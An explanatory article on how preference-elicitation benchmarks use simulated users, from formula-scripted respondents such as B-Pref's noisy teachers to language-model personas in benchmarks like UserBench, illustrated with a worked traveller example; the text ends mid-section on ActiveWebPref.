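# Simulated users in benchmarks of preference elicitation

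## What simulated users are and why elicitation benchmarks use them

Preference elicitation means inferring what a person wants from their answers to questions. Market researchers use it to learn which product features buyers value, and AI developers use it to learn goals that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. An elicitation method is a procedure for choosing the questions and inferring preferences from the answers. To find out which of two methods is better, researchers need someone to answer the questions, and most benchmarks use a simulated user, a program that answers in place of a person.

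A traveller choosing between trips makes a convenient small case. Suppose that the value she places on a trip is

value = −price − w × hours

with the price in euros. The number w is what she would pay to save one hour, and the method has to find it. Research tasks often have the same form with more unknowns. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) sets up a flight-booking game with a linear reward over eight features of a flight. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) takes over a flight task from Qiu and colleagues, in which a user has hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

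### The elicitation loop

Suppose the traveller's w is 26 euros, and the method initially assumes that w lies between 0 and 80. It first offers her a slow trip and a fast one that saves two hours and costs 80 euros more. Someone with w = 40 would be indifferent, so when she chooses the slow trip, the method rules out values above 40. The next fast trip saves two hours for 40 euros more, which puts the break-even point at 20, and she takes it. She chooses the slow trip in the third question, where the break-even point is 30, and the fast trip in the fourth, where it is 25. The range is now 25 to 30. If the budget is four questions, the method reports the midpoint, 27.5.

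Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, explain why questions should halve the range of possible values, in the context of products with many features. If all remaining values are equally likely, a question that splits the range into shares π and 1 − π leaves π² + (1 − π)² of it on average. An even split therefore leaves 50% of the range, compared with 62.5% for a split of one quarter to three quarters. They also rule out questions in which one option is better on every count, such as a trip that is both cheaper and faster, because the answer would give no information. With several unknown weights, the range becomes a many-sided region, and their method cuts it across its longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest. Choosing the next question for the information its answer is expected to give is called active query selection.

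There is less agreement on when to stop asking questions. Benchmarks usually fix the number of questions in advance or stop when the expected improvement becomes small, while a real person stops when she is satisfied. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, surveyed 48 experiments on methods that help a decision maker balance conflicting objectives. In 27 of them, the process ended when the decision maker was satisfied, but no experiment with a simulated decision maker used that rule.

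The loop above also treats every answer as correct. If the traveller had mistakenly chosen the fast trip on the first question, the range would have become 40 to 80, three truthful answers would have narrowed it to 40 to 45, and the method would have reported 42.5. No further question of this kind could bring the estimate back to 26. How often respondents make mistakes, and on which questions, therefore strongly affects which method appears to perform well. Toubia and colleagues expected their adaptive questions to do best with accurate respondents who differ widely from one another, and their simulations supported this.

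### What a benchmark compares

The most direct score is the error in the inferred reward, which is 1.5 euros per hour in the example. Weights have no natural scale, so this number is meaningful only because the weight on price is fixed at 1. Toubia and colleagues report the root mean square error between the estimated and true weights over many simulated respondents.

Regret is the value lost by acting on the estimate. Suppose the traveller later faces a fast trip that saves two hours for 54 euros. A system that estimates w at 27.5 would recommend it, but her true w is 26, so the two hours are worth only 52 euros to her and she loses 2 euros. Regret is zero for any pair of trips with a break-even point outside the gap between 26 and 27.5, because the error in w then doesn't change her decision. Benchmarks in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward,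 often measure the value obtained instead. For example, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the true reward the trained program collects as a share of what it would have collected had it trained on the true reward.

Agreement on held-out choices is the share of new choices that the estimate predicts correctly. If break-even points are spread evenly from 0 to 80, the estimate and the traveller disagree on about 2% of pairs. This measure requires only choices, so it is the natural measure for studies with people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) scored the probability that a model gave to each person's answers on new items, and tracked the gain minute by minute to account for speed.

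All of these scores depend on how many questions the method may ask, so benchmarks compare methods at the same number of questions or plot the score against that number. The limit on questions stands in for human patience. Toubia, Simester and colleagues observed in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* that respondents on the web tire quickly, and commercial studies need reasonable estimates from fewer questions. But the number of questions is a crude measure of effort. The fourth question above asked the traveller to compare two trips whose values differ by 2 euros, and she may find that harder than several easy questions together. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, however, argue that real respondents will rarely be indifferent between evenly balanced options, and they saw no fatigue in their own study with people. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate mental demand from 1 to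 7. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, propose dividing the reward a user gains by the burden on her, which can include the number of turns, the mental load and the time spent waiting.

The type of respondent limits which scores a benchmark can use. A benchmark can compute the error in w and the exact regret only for a simulated user, because a real traveller's true w is unknown. But a simulated user does not get tired, and any measure of its effort beyond a count of turns or seconds depends on the designer's assumptions.

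### What a simulated user consists of

The designer of a simulated user has to specify three things. The first is the true reward, which defines what the user wants and is here the number 26. The second is the response model, the rule that turns preferences into answers, including slips, ties and refusals. The third is what the user knows and reveals, which covers everything else that can pass to the method. This includes whether the program has access to its own w, whether it would state the number if asked, and whether it volunteers information.

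| Respondent | What it wants | How it answers | What it knows and reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | A reward function | Always picks the better option | Exact value of each option; gives only its choice |
| Noisy formula | A reward function | Usually picks the better option, with errors set by a formula | Exact value of each option; gives its choice, sometimes a tie or a refusal |
| Language-model persona | A description in words, with or without a definite target behind it | Whatever the language model generates | Everything in its instructions; can reveal anything it can phrase |

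The perfect oracle is the simplest of the three. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking which of two short clips of their behaviour was better. In some runs people answered, and in others a "synthetic oracle" immediately named the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task, or declared a tie if the rewards were equal. An oracle for the traveller would pick the better trip even if the two differed by a cent.

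Some simulated users have a reward function but sometimes give answers that don't match it. In the simulations of Toubia, Hauser and Simester, each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution, and a logit formula sets the probability of each choice, so errors are common between options of similar value and rare between very different ones. The same approach can cover answers that give more information than a choice. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives each synthetic participant strong preferences on a few qualities and none on the rest. Some of these participants also confirm or remove the qualities that the system has inferred from their choices, with a 10% chance of error on each.

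To simulate a user with a persona, the designer gives a language model a description, such as a consultant who flies every week and hates waiting, and lets it talk. The description contains no w unless the designer adds one, and nobody has written down the response model. The designer also has to decide how to control what the persona reveals. *UserBench* (2025) uses a language model to write the messages of a traveller with definite preferences, such as a dislike of layovers, and controls when those preferences come out. A separate step sorts each message from the tested system by whether it asks concretely about a preference the simulated user holds, asks about one it lacks, asks only vaguely, or does something else. If several turns pass without a concrete question about a preference the user holds, the environment brings up one of the remaining preferences at random. A rule then checks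 the final answer against the correct one, which the designer has set. Such control is hard to get right. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) collects failures from earlier work, including simulated users who are too helpful and simulated users who disclose information too early.

### The case for simulation

*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) makes the fullest case for simulation, arguing that it offers "repeatable and reproducible evaluations at a low cost" and saves real users' time. The paper compares simulation with the usual alternatives. Fixed collections of test data are repeatable but cannot react to what a system does. Studies with participants reflect real behavior but are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Live tests on customers give the researcher little control over who the users are, and a bad version of the system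 harms real people.

Simulated users save the time people would spend answering comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind one of their robot experiments would take between 35 minutes and an hour to answer. That is manageable for a single demonstration, but a benchmark needs a new set of answers for every repetition of every method on every task. At the ten repetitions per setting that Lee and colleagues use, one method on one task would take six to ten hours.

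Even a well-funded study cannot simply test several methods on the same person, because people learn about their own preferences as they answer. A traveller who has answered one method's questions has already thought about what an hour is worth to her when the second method begins. Afsar and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would need many people who use the methods in different orders, and that people with expertise and a stake in the outcome are seldom available in such numbers. A simulated user can easily be reset to its starting state before each method is tested.

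Simulated users also let experimenters control the preferences being elicited. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) runs its simulated experiments on an artificial mushroom-foraging task because the experimenters can set the reward function directly, including how many features count towards it. That let them show that their method's advantage grows as fewer features count. To vary the number of features with people, they would have had to find some who care about exactly two features, or exactly five.

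Simulated users give a benchmark a known right answer, which no amount of money or patience could get from real people. Toubia, Hauser and Simester list this among the advantages of simulation, since the true preference weights are "unobserved in studies with actual consumers". They add that simulations are only a first step, because every characteristic the experimenter holds fixed is an assumption.

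Balog and Zhai answer that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They cite search engine testing, where the lists of relevant documents are always incomplete but still tend to rank the systems in the same order as complete lists would. The same reasoning applies to simulated users only if a simulator's flaws affect all methods about equally. This condition can fail, as with the halving procedure. One early wrong answer ruins its estimate, while a method that allowed for errors could recover, so a simulated user that never errs favors the halving procedure.

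### A short history

Marketing researchers were testing conjoint analysis, which infers the worth of product features from buyers' choices or ratings, on simulated respondents by 1978. In optimisation with several conflicting objectives, a 1996 survey cited by Afsar and colleagues counted eight comparisons in which a utility function stood in for the decision maker and six with people. Afsar and colleagues' own count, 25 years later, found that 30 of 48 experiments used people, but 18 of those relied on a single person, often an author of the paper. Preference-based reinforcement learning had synthetic feedback by 2012, when Wilson and colleagues generated answers from the same statistical model that their method used for inference. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues extended the use of a perfect oracle to deep neural networks and ran it alongside human contractors. Language-model personas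 were introduced to elicitation research in 2023, when Li and colleagues tried GPT-4 with invented biographies as a stand-in for their participants. By 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* called language models in the user's role the "dominant paradigm" for testing systems that act over many turns. Researchers still simulate users with formulas, as in *From Weights to Words* (2026), which runs its synthetic participants alongside experiments with people.

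### Graders and simulated polls

Simulated users are easy to confuse with models that grade outputs, often called LLM-as-a-judge. A grader marks a finished text or conversation. It has no hidden w, and its mark can't affect the assistant's next question. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) treats simulated users and graders as two separate ways of evaluating an assistant for programmers. In the same experiment, a simulated user can hold the conversation and a grader can then mark it. The distinction is not sharp, though, since Balog and Zhai count a model that labels search results as a specialised simulator of a human annotator.

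A simulated opinion poll asks many personas a few questions and compares the spread of their answers with that of a population. Elicitation instead asks one respondent many questions, and the answers need to be consistent with each other. A thousand personas could reproduce the average value of an hour in a national survey even if none of them answered two questions in line with the same w. Such a panel might be good enough for a pollster, but no member would have stable preferences for an elicitation method to learn.

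## Respondents scripted by a formula

A scripted respondent computes its answers from the true reward, so its designer can state exactly how often it errs and on which questions. The limiting case is the perfect oracle, which uses only the sign of the difference in value between two options. Many other designs also use the size of the difference to set the chance of an error.

### The Boltzmann rule

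The standard formula follows from a single assumption, that the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is proportional to the gap in value. If P is the probability of choosing A, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × (value of A − value of B)

and solving for P gives

P = exp(β × value of A) / (exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. A respondent that follows it is called Boltzmann-rational, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the respondent approaches the perfect oracle. The same formula also describes a traveller who misjudges the value of each trip by a random amount and picks the one that looks better, if the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution with a spread proportional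 to 1/β.

For a gap of 1, the better option wins with probability 0.525 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 10. The traveller would pay 52 euros for the two hours that each fast trip saves. The halving procedure's four questions have price differences of 80, 40, 60 and 50 euros, so their gaps are 28, 12, 8 and 2 euros. At β = 0.1 per euro, her chance of error is 6% on the first question, then 23%, 31% and 45%, and she gets all four right in only 27% of runs. At β = 1 she gets all four right in 88% of runs, and nearly all her errors fall on the last question. Repeatedly halving the range therefore leads to the questions that a Boltzmann-rational respondent answers least reliably.

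### β has no meaning without a unit

The formula contains β only as a multiplier of value, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. If the traveller's prices are written in cents instead of euros while β stays at 0.1, her 2-euro gap becomes a gap of 200. Her preferences are the same, but she goes from choosing almost at random to making about two errors in a billion answers. Readers of a paper that reports β = 1 therefore also need to know the typical size of the reward gaps to judge how reliable its simulated users are.

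The same property limits what a method can learn from choices. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each agent its own β, and its mechanism estimates only the product of β and the agent's cost parameters. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the scale of the response error along with the utility parameters, and judges accuracy on the ratio of those parameters to that scale. The traveller is an easier case because her weight on price is fixed at 1. Her sensitivity to price therefore reveals β, her sensitivity to time reveals β × w, and dividing the second by the first gives w.

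Some designers let the noise depend on the pair of options. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) compares several noise settings in a model where a user prefers whichever item lies closer to an ideal point. With a constant noise parameter, questions about items that lie far apart have an advantage. Dividing the parameter by a measure of that distance removes this advantage, and another variant makes the parameter decay exponentially with distance. Each setting reflects a different assumption about what confuses people, and the choice of setting changes which questions an active method asks.

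### SimTeacher, line by line

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because earlier work had tested preference-based reinforcement learning almost entirely on perfect oracles. Their scripted respondent, SimTeacher, receives two clips of a program's behaviour, each 50 time steps long in the walking tasks and 25 in the robot-arm tasks. It then works through the following steps:

1. **Skip.** If even the better clip's total reward falls below a threshold, SimTeacher gives no answer and the learner discards the question.
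2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, it declares the clips equally good.
3. **Noisy choice.** Otherwise it draws a preference from the Boltzmann rule.
4. **Slip.** With probability ε, it reverses the preference it has just drawn.

Because of this order, two equally bad clips produce a skip rather than a tie. A traveller scripted this way would skip a pair of dreadful trips, declare a tie between decent trips a few euros apart, and choose with some noise in all other cases.

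Step 3 can also make the respondent short-sighted. In a clip of H steps, SimTeacher multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H − t), so later steps count more. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step has 0.9^49, or about 0.006, of the weight of the last, and the final seven steps carry more than half of the total weight. The robot-arm tasks use 25-step clips, so with the same γ the first step has a relative weight of about 0.08. The skip and tie checks use unweighted totals, so a short-sighted SimTeacher would count every step equally when checking for skips and ties, but would base its preferences mostly on the end of the clip.

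B-Pref's six teachers are six settings of this procedure. Oracle has infinite β and no other flaw, and each of the others departs from it in one respect:

| Teacher | Departure from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares ties between similar clips |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 |

Because reward scales differ between tasks, Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for Skip and Equal at 10% of the average reward the current program collects over the length of one clip. The thresholds rise as the program improves, so the same two clips can receive a preference early in training and a tie later.

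β stays at 1 in every task, whatever the scale of the rewards. Suppose one clip earns 0.1 more reward per step than the other. Over 50 steps the gap is 5 and Stoc picks the better clip with probability 0.993, while over 25 steps the gap is 2.5 and the probability falls to 0.924. If the task's designer had multiplied all rewards by 10, Stoc would hardly ever err in either case. Stoc's reliability therefore varies from task to task, so a method's loss under Stoc on one task is not directly comparable with its loss on another.

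### What B-Pref found

The benchmark has four control tasks. In two, a simulated body learns to walk (Walker and Quadruped), and in the other two a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep an object into a target. Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms. PrefPPO is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE reuses old experience, relabelling it whenever its estimate of the reward changes. For a fair comparison, they gave both algorithms a period of exploration without feedback and the same rule for choosing questions. For each setting, they reported the average of the middle half of the ten runs.

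PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that give wrong answers. Softening the labels, so that the learner treats each answer as 95% certain, helped only marginally in a test with Mistake on Walker. Stoc's errors often hurt both algorithms even though they assume the right kind of error, fitting their rewards with the same Boltzmann rule that Stoc uses to answer. Theorems on misspecification cover the further harm when the assumed kind of error is wrong.

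On Quadruped, skipped and tied answers led to better results than perfect ones. Lee and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. Ties may help because they give information about the size of the gap between two options, while an oracle's answer gives only its direction. Suppose the traveller's w is known to lie between 20 and 30, and the next question has its break-even point at 25. If she chooses a trip, the remaining range is 5 euros wide. If she instead declares a tie whenever two trips are within 3 euros of each other, and the method uses this threshold, a tie on a two-hour saving narrows the range to 23.5 to 26.5. B-Pref's learners aren't given the threshold, but a tie still trains them to give the two clips similar rewards, while an oracle's answer would push the rewards apart.

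Lee and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing questions, testing PEBBLE on Quadruped with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 questions. Uniform sampling picks pairs of clips at random. Uncertainty sampling picks pairs on which several reward models disagree, or on which a single model's prediction is close to even. Coverage sampling picks dissimilar clips, and hybrid methods filter for uncertainty before picking dissimilar clips from those that remain. The uncertainty-based methods did best, while coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

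Uncertainty sampling also drew more ties from the Equal teacher than the other schemes did, yet it still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs carry more information even when the answer is a tie. But this result depends on a respondent who recognizes a close call and reports it. If the interface forced a person to choose, some of those ties would become errors. With the Oracle teacher, asking more questions early or late in training brought no big gain over an even schedule in most environments.

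Lee and colleagues deliberately changed one flaw at a time to isolate each flaw's effect. They grant that each teacher on its own "may not exactly model real human behavior" and invite others to combine them. But combining flaws can have unintended effects. Suppose one clip earns a constant amount more than the other at each of 50 steps. Short-sighted weighting with γ = 0.9 shrinks the summed gap from 50 times that amount to about 10 times. If β is finite, this has the same effect as dividing β by five, so a designer who meant to add only forgetfulness also adds noise.

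### A catalogue of scripted errors

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses both of the teachers that give wrong answers, and notes that a stochastic teacher is noisy on close comparisons, while a mistaken teacher "corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike". No single β can reproduce the mistaken teacher's errors. If a traveller reverses 10% of her answers whatever the gap, matching that rate takes β = 1.1 for a 2-euro gap and β = 0.08 for a 28-euro gap.

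Other designers add a random error to the values and let the respondent choose whichever option then looks better. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the respondent judges each of two rewards with an independent error, so it is less likely to prefer the lower one when the gap between them is larger. The simulated decision maker in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) also picks the higher of two noisy utilities, and when it can adjust limits on its objectives instead, those adjustments are noisy too. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates a decision maker who ranks alternatives and places blank cards between them to show how strongly she prefers one to the next. The number of cards is proportional to the gap in utility plus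 a normally distributed error, rounded down. This decision maker never declares a tie, except in one dedicated study.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) simulate a noisy respondent that adds a number drawn uniformly from −δ to δ to one option's value before comparing it with the other's. The respondent therefore never makes a mistake when the two values differ by more than δ.

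These similar-looking rules lead to different results for the same elicitation method. The table shows the traveller's chance of error on each of her four questions and the chance that the halving procedure gets four correct answers.

| Response model | Gap of €28 | €12 | €8 | €2 | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 per euro | 6% | 23% | 31% | 45% | 27% |
| Normal error in the gap, standard deviation €10 | 0.3% | 12% | 21% | 42% | 40% |
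| Even error between −€10 and €10 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 54% |
| Answers reversed 10% of the time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The first three respondents are almost equally unreliable on the closest call, but they differ on the easy questions, where errors do the most damage to the halving procedure. The procedure cannot recover from an error on the first question, which happens in 6% of runs with the Boltzmann respondent and never with the bounded one. The respondent who reverses 10% of her answers is the most likely to answer all four questions correctly, but also the most likely to get the first one wrong.

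Errors can depend on features of the options as well as their values. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, scripted teachers that err more on pairs of similar clips, or on pairs that differ strongly in the forces applied at a robot's joints, which can make a movement look unstable. Another teacher reverses the answers on which the learner's current reward model is least certain. They used these teachers to test RIME, an algorithm that detects and corrects suspicious answers and was designed for errors spread evenly over all pairs. The tasks were Walker, Quadruped and a running task called HalfCheetah, with 10% to 40% of answers reversed and five runs per setting.

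At the same error rate, which answers were wrong made a large difference. With 30% of answers reversed on HalfCheetah, RIME's average return was 473 when the errors were spread evenly and 182 when they fell where the learner was least certain. But structured errors were sometimes easier to handle than even ones. On Walker at a 40% error rate, the return was 120 with even errors and 360 when the errors fell on similar clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that wrong answers about similar clips do less damage because such clips have similar rewards.

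They also compared RIME with three algorithms that have no explicit defence against wrong answers. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good algorithms would each fail to come first in 75% of settings on average, so the evidence against RIME is strong only on HalfCheetah. The teacher that targets the learner's uncertainty is more useful as a stress test than as a model of a human annotator. People answering questions cannot see inside the reward model, so they would reproduce this teacher's pattern of errors only if they happened to find the same pairs hard.

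### Where the settings come from

Many papers copy their settings from earlier work. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes its β of 1, γ of 0.9 and 10% mistake rate from B-Pref, and adds a harsher set with a β of 0.5 and a 20% mistake rate. It applies them to feedback on single clips, which its simulated user labels good or bad by comparing a score with a threshold. B-Pref did not base its values on human data, and it is unclear whether they keep their original meaning with a different kind of answer and a different reward scale.

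The 10% figure has also changed meaning. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) learns which explanations of a Sudoku step a person finds easiest to follow. Its simulated users mislabel 10% of pairs, a rate for which it cites Christiano and colleagues. In that earlier work, however, 10% was the chance that a person answers at random, and since half of random answers are right, only 5% of answers would be wrong. The 10% was also an assumption in the learning method, while the simulated respondent made no errors. Foschini and colleagues use a constant error rate because people make mistakes however far apart the options are, which supports a constant rate but not the choice of 10%.

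The same simulated users are indifferent between two explanations with probability exp(−β × gap), again with β = 1. Their preferences depend on several features of an explanation, such as how many facts it uses. Foschini and colleagues set each feature's weight to 10 raised to a random power between −2 and 2, so that some features clearly matter more than others. If two explanations differ by one unit in a single feature, the user is indifferent 99% of the time when that feature's weight is 0.01, and almost never when it is 100. How often these users decline to choose therefore depends far more on the random weights than on β.

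Other papers justify their noise as plausible. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* argues that people distinguish near-equal options less reliably than clearly different ones, and *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* says that its noise captures inconsistency and imprecision. Both points are reasonable, but they fit every row of the table above except the last.

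Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, call their Bradley-Terry respondent realistic. It chooses an item with probability equal to that item's share of the two items' combined value. In their data on footballers, it would choose a player priced at 30 million euros over one priced at 10 million in 75% of comparisons. They also describe an exponential form for other kinds of data, which, with prices in millions, would choose the more expensive player almost every time. The share formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 applied to the logarithm of the price, so two Bradley-Terry respondents with the same β can have very different error rates depending on whether the rule uses the price or its logarithm.

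Designers must also choose the respondents' true rewards, and they usually argue that their choice is neutral. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) study how to rank explanations of a classifier's decisions. Their simulated user makes no errors and has a utility function of the same form as the one their method fits. They draw each weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then scale the weights to add up to 1. They say this tests the method on "an arbitrary user" and avoids bias towards any criterion.

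The draw treats all criteria alike, but it produces some kinds of user far less often than others. With twelve criteria, as in their worked example, a user who puts at least half of the total weight on one criterion turns up about once in 40 million draws. If the twelve weights were drawn by Foschini and colleagues' rule, the largest would typically be about twice the next. A benchmark built on the first draw therefore provides almost no evidence about single-minded users, and one built on the second provides little about users who care about everything equally.

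Real preferences may not resemble either draw. When Zilberstein and colleagues elicited weights from 26 people on six goals for allocating donor hearts, the average weight was 0.37 for life years gained and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. A draw that treats the six goals alike would average one sixth for each. The volunteers came from academic communities, so the figures may not generalize, but they suggest that people share some priorities that independent random draws leave out. In a study with 30 people, Foschini and colleagues also found that their system generated questions up to ten times faster than in their simulations. They attribute this to simulated users sometimes preferring complicated explanations that take long to compute.

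When nobody knows the right noise level, testing several is more defensible than choosing one. Zilberstein and colleagues did this when selecting an algorithm for their heart study. They compared several algorithms on random weights over six goals, with 20 trials per setting. Without noise, their own algorithm needed about as many questions as a rival based on binary search over the attributes. As they gradually raised δ to 0.1, the rival's error grew the most, leaving their algorithm with 30% less error. They cite this robustness as a major reason for using their algorithm with the study's 26 volunteers.

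The volunteers' answers also provide a rough check on the limit of 0.1. Each volunteer answered ten further questions, and 91.2% of these answers agreed with the fitted utility function to within that margin. Some of the other 8.8% may reflect errors in the fitted weights, but any that don't are larger mistakes than the bounded respondent can make. Recorded answers like these could also be used to fit the response model, including β.

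## Respondents played by language models

A scripted respondent can answer only the kinds of question its formula covers. The traveller's formula can be used to pick between two trips, but not to explain what she dislikes about long journeys. A persona respondent can answer both questions because a language model writes its replies, but the designer has to describe the traveller's preferences in words instead of numbers.

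### Building a persona respondent

The designer first describes a person for the model to imitate. Li and colleagues used a different kind of description for each of their three domains. For news recommendations, they wrote short biographies, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For questions about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, they named a moral theory, as in "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics." For checking email addresses, they gave the model a regular expression, a formal pattern that defines which addresses are valid.

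Language models can also write the descriptions of simulated users. *PB-GRPO* (2026), which trains assistants to adapt to their users, expands short profiles from an older dialogue dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and adds a hidden preference to each. Its 128 training personas cover 32 hidden preferences. The four personas that share a preference differ in manner and situation, so an assistant that satisfies all four has probably responded to the preference rather than to one way of talking. *PRISM-X* (2026) instead gives GPT-4o information about real people: each participant's demographics, the instructions they wrote for a chatbot, and their own account of their values.

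The description then goes into a prompt. Li and colleagues added only a request for the shortest possible answer and the question itself. The prompt for ColBench, which *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reproduces, is stricter. It contains the user's problem, some hidden information and the dialogue so far, and it limits the reply to two sentences. The model must answer from the hidden information or say that it doesn't know. An added persona text sets only personality and style, so the designer can change how the user talks without changing what she wants. But if the designer forgets to include seat preferences in the hidden information, a simulated traveller can't say whether she likes the aisle.

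Most designs also control when the simulated user reveals preferences. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of assistants' memory, the simulated user shows preferences through behaviour and never declares them. When a reply touches on a preference, the user takes a position once and returns to the task. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) plans 10 to 14 sessions for each persona and lists the preferences to reveal in each. *iPrefBench* (2026) checked whether its simulated user followed such rules. In conversations with four assistants, 96.6% of the simulated user's replies stuck to the profile or the hidden context and volunteered nothing extra. This is good evidence that the model follows instructions, but a simulated traveller could follow its profile perfectly and still not talk like a real traveller.

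Finally, the designer chooses an answer format and a way to score the result. Choices, rankings and ratings are easy to process. Free text needs a further step to decide what an answer revealed, and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* uses three language models for this, each from a different laboratory. The models receive the conversation and the names of the preferences, but not their current values. Code checks the assistant's beliefs against the plan.

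### Where the right answer sits

Persona benchmarks take their right answers from a written list of hidden attributes, a later judgment by the persona model, or a real person's recorded choices. *UserBench* uses a written list, as does ActiveWebPref, the benchmark that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*. In one condition of *PRISM-X*, the simulated user talks to four assistants and then ranks them. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses the recorded choices of people from five published studies. It gives a model each person's background or attitudes to privacy, then compares the model's decisions about sharing data with the person's own. The description leaves out the test questions and the person's answers to them.

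| Location of the right answer | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A written list | *UserBench*, ActiveWebPref | The method found or served what the designer wrote down |
| The persona model's later judgements | *PRISM-X*, simulated conversations | The method suits this model under this prompt |
| A real person's recorded choices | *PrivacySIM* | The model predicts these people on these questions |

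Recorded choices are an awkward fit for elicitation, although they look like the best of the three. An elicitation method invents questions as it goes, and the record contains answers only to questions someone asked at the time. Suppose a benchmark has forty real bookings by one traveller. It can score a method's predictions on those bookings, but if the method asks about any other trip, the persona model has to make up the answer. The method could then correctly infer the preferences behind the made-up answers and lose points because the real traveller's preferences are different.

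The categories can also mix. *PB-GRPO* writes down each hidden preference, but a language model judges how well the dialogue satisfied it. A high score therefore depends on what the judge counts as, for example, patient listening.

### *UserBench*

*UserBench* covers flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. It includes 82 preferences and 902 indirect ways of expressing them, about eleven for each. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say that she keeps a packed schedule and likes to minimise transit time. For each part of the trip, the search results mix three options that satisfy all the traveller's preferences with ten that violate at least one and five that are irrelevant or absurd. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and everything else scores 0.

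GPT-4o plays the user, but the prompt for its replies never contains the whole list of preferences. One step sorts the assistant's messages. If it classifies a message as a concrete question about a listed preference, the reply prompt includes only that preference and a suggested indirect phrasing. If the message is vague, or asks about something on which the user has no preference, the environment returns a fixed sentence. For ordinary conversation, the reply prompt contains no preferences and requires a neutral, half-hearted answer, so the user could deny a preference she has if the sorting step misclassified a real question as ordinary conversation.

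The sorting step fills much of the role that a response model has in a scripted respondent, and its decisions can look arbitrary. In a published example, Claude 4 Sonnet asked four questions in one message, about connecting flights, airlines, amenities and bags. The environment accepted the message and revealed one preference. Claude's next message repeated the last three questions, and the reply was that it was too vague. Two turns later Claude asked about airlines alone, and the user, who had had an airline preference all along, said that she always felt well taken care of with United. The sorting prompt also returns only one preference when several match, so asking four good questions at once reveals no more than asking one.

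The simulated user also reveals a random preference when a conversation stalls for three turns, which affects the scores. In the main test, where assistants could recommend one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o learned 27.3% of the preferences and the much smaller Qwen3-8B learned 28.9%. But GPT-4o obtained 24.1% by asking and Qwen3-8B only 11.2%, with the rest coming from the stall rule. *UserBench* reports the two figures separately, because comparing assistants by the total would credit Qwen3-8B for preferences revealed only when its conversations stalled.

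### ActiveWebPref

Wang and colleagues study an assistant that serves the same person over many tasks. A question may be worth asking over several bookings even if it isn't for one. In their example, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15 and its answer improves each relevant task by 0.05, so the total benefit exceeds the penalty from the fourth use. An assistant using current-task valuation, which counts only the benefit to the task at hand, would never ask it.

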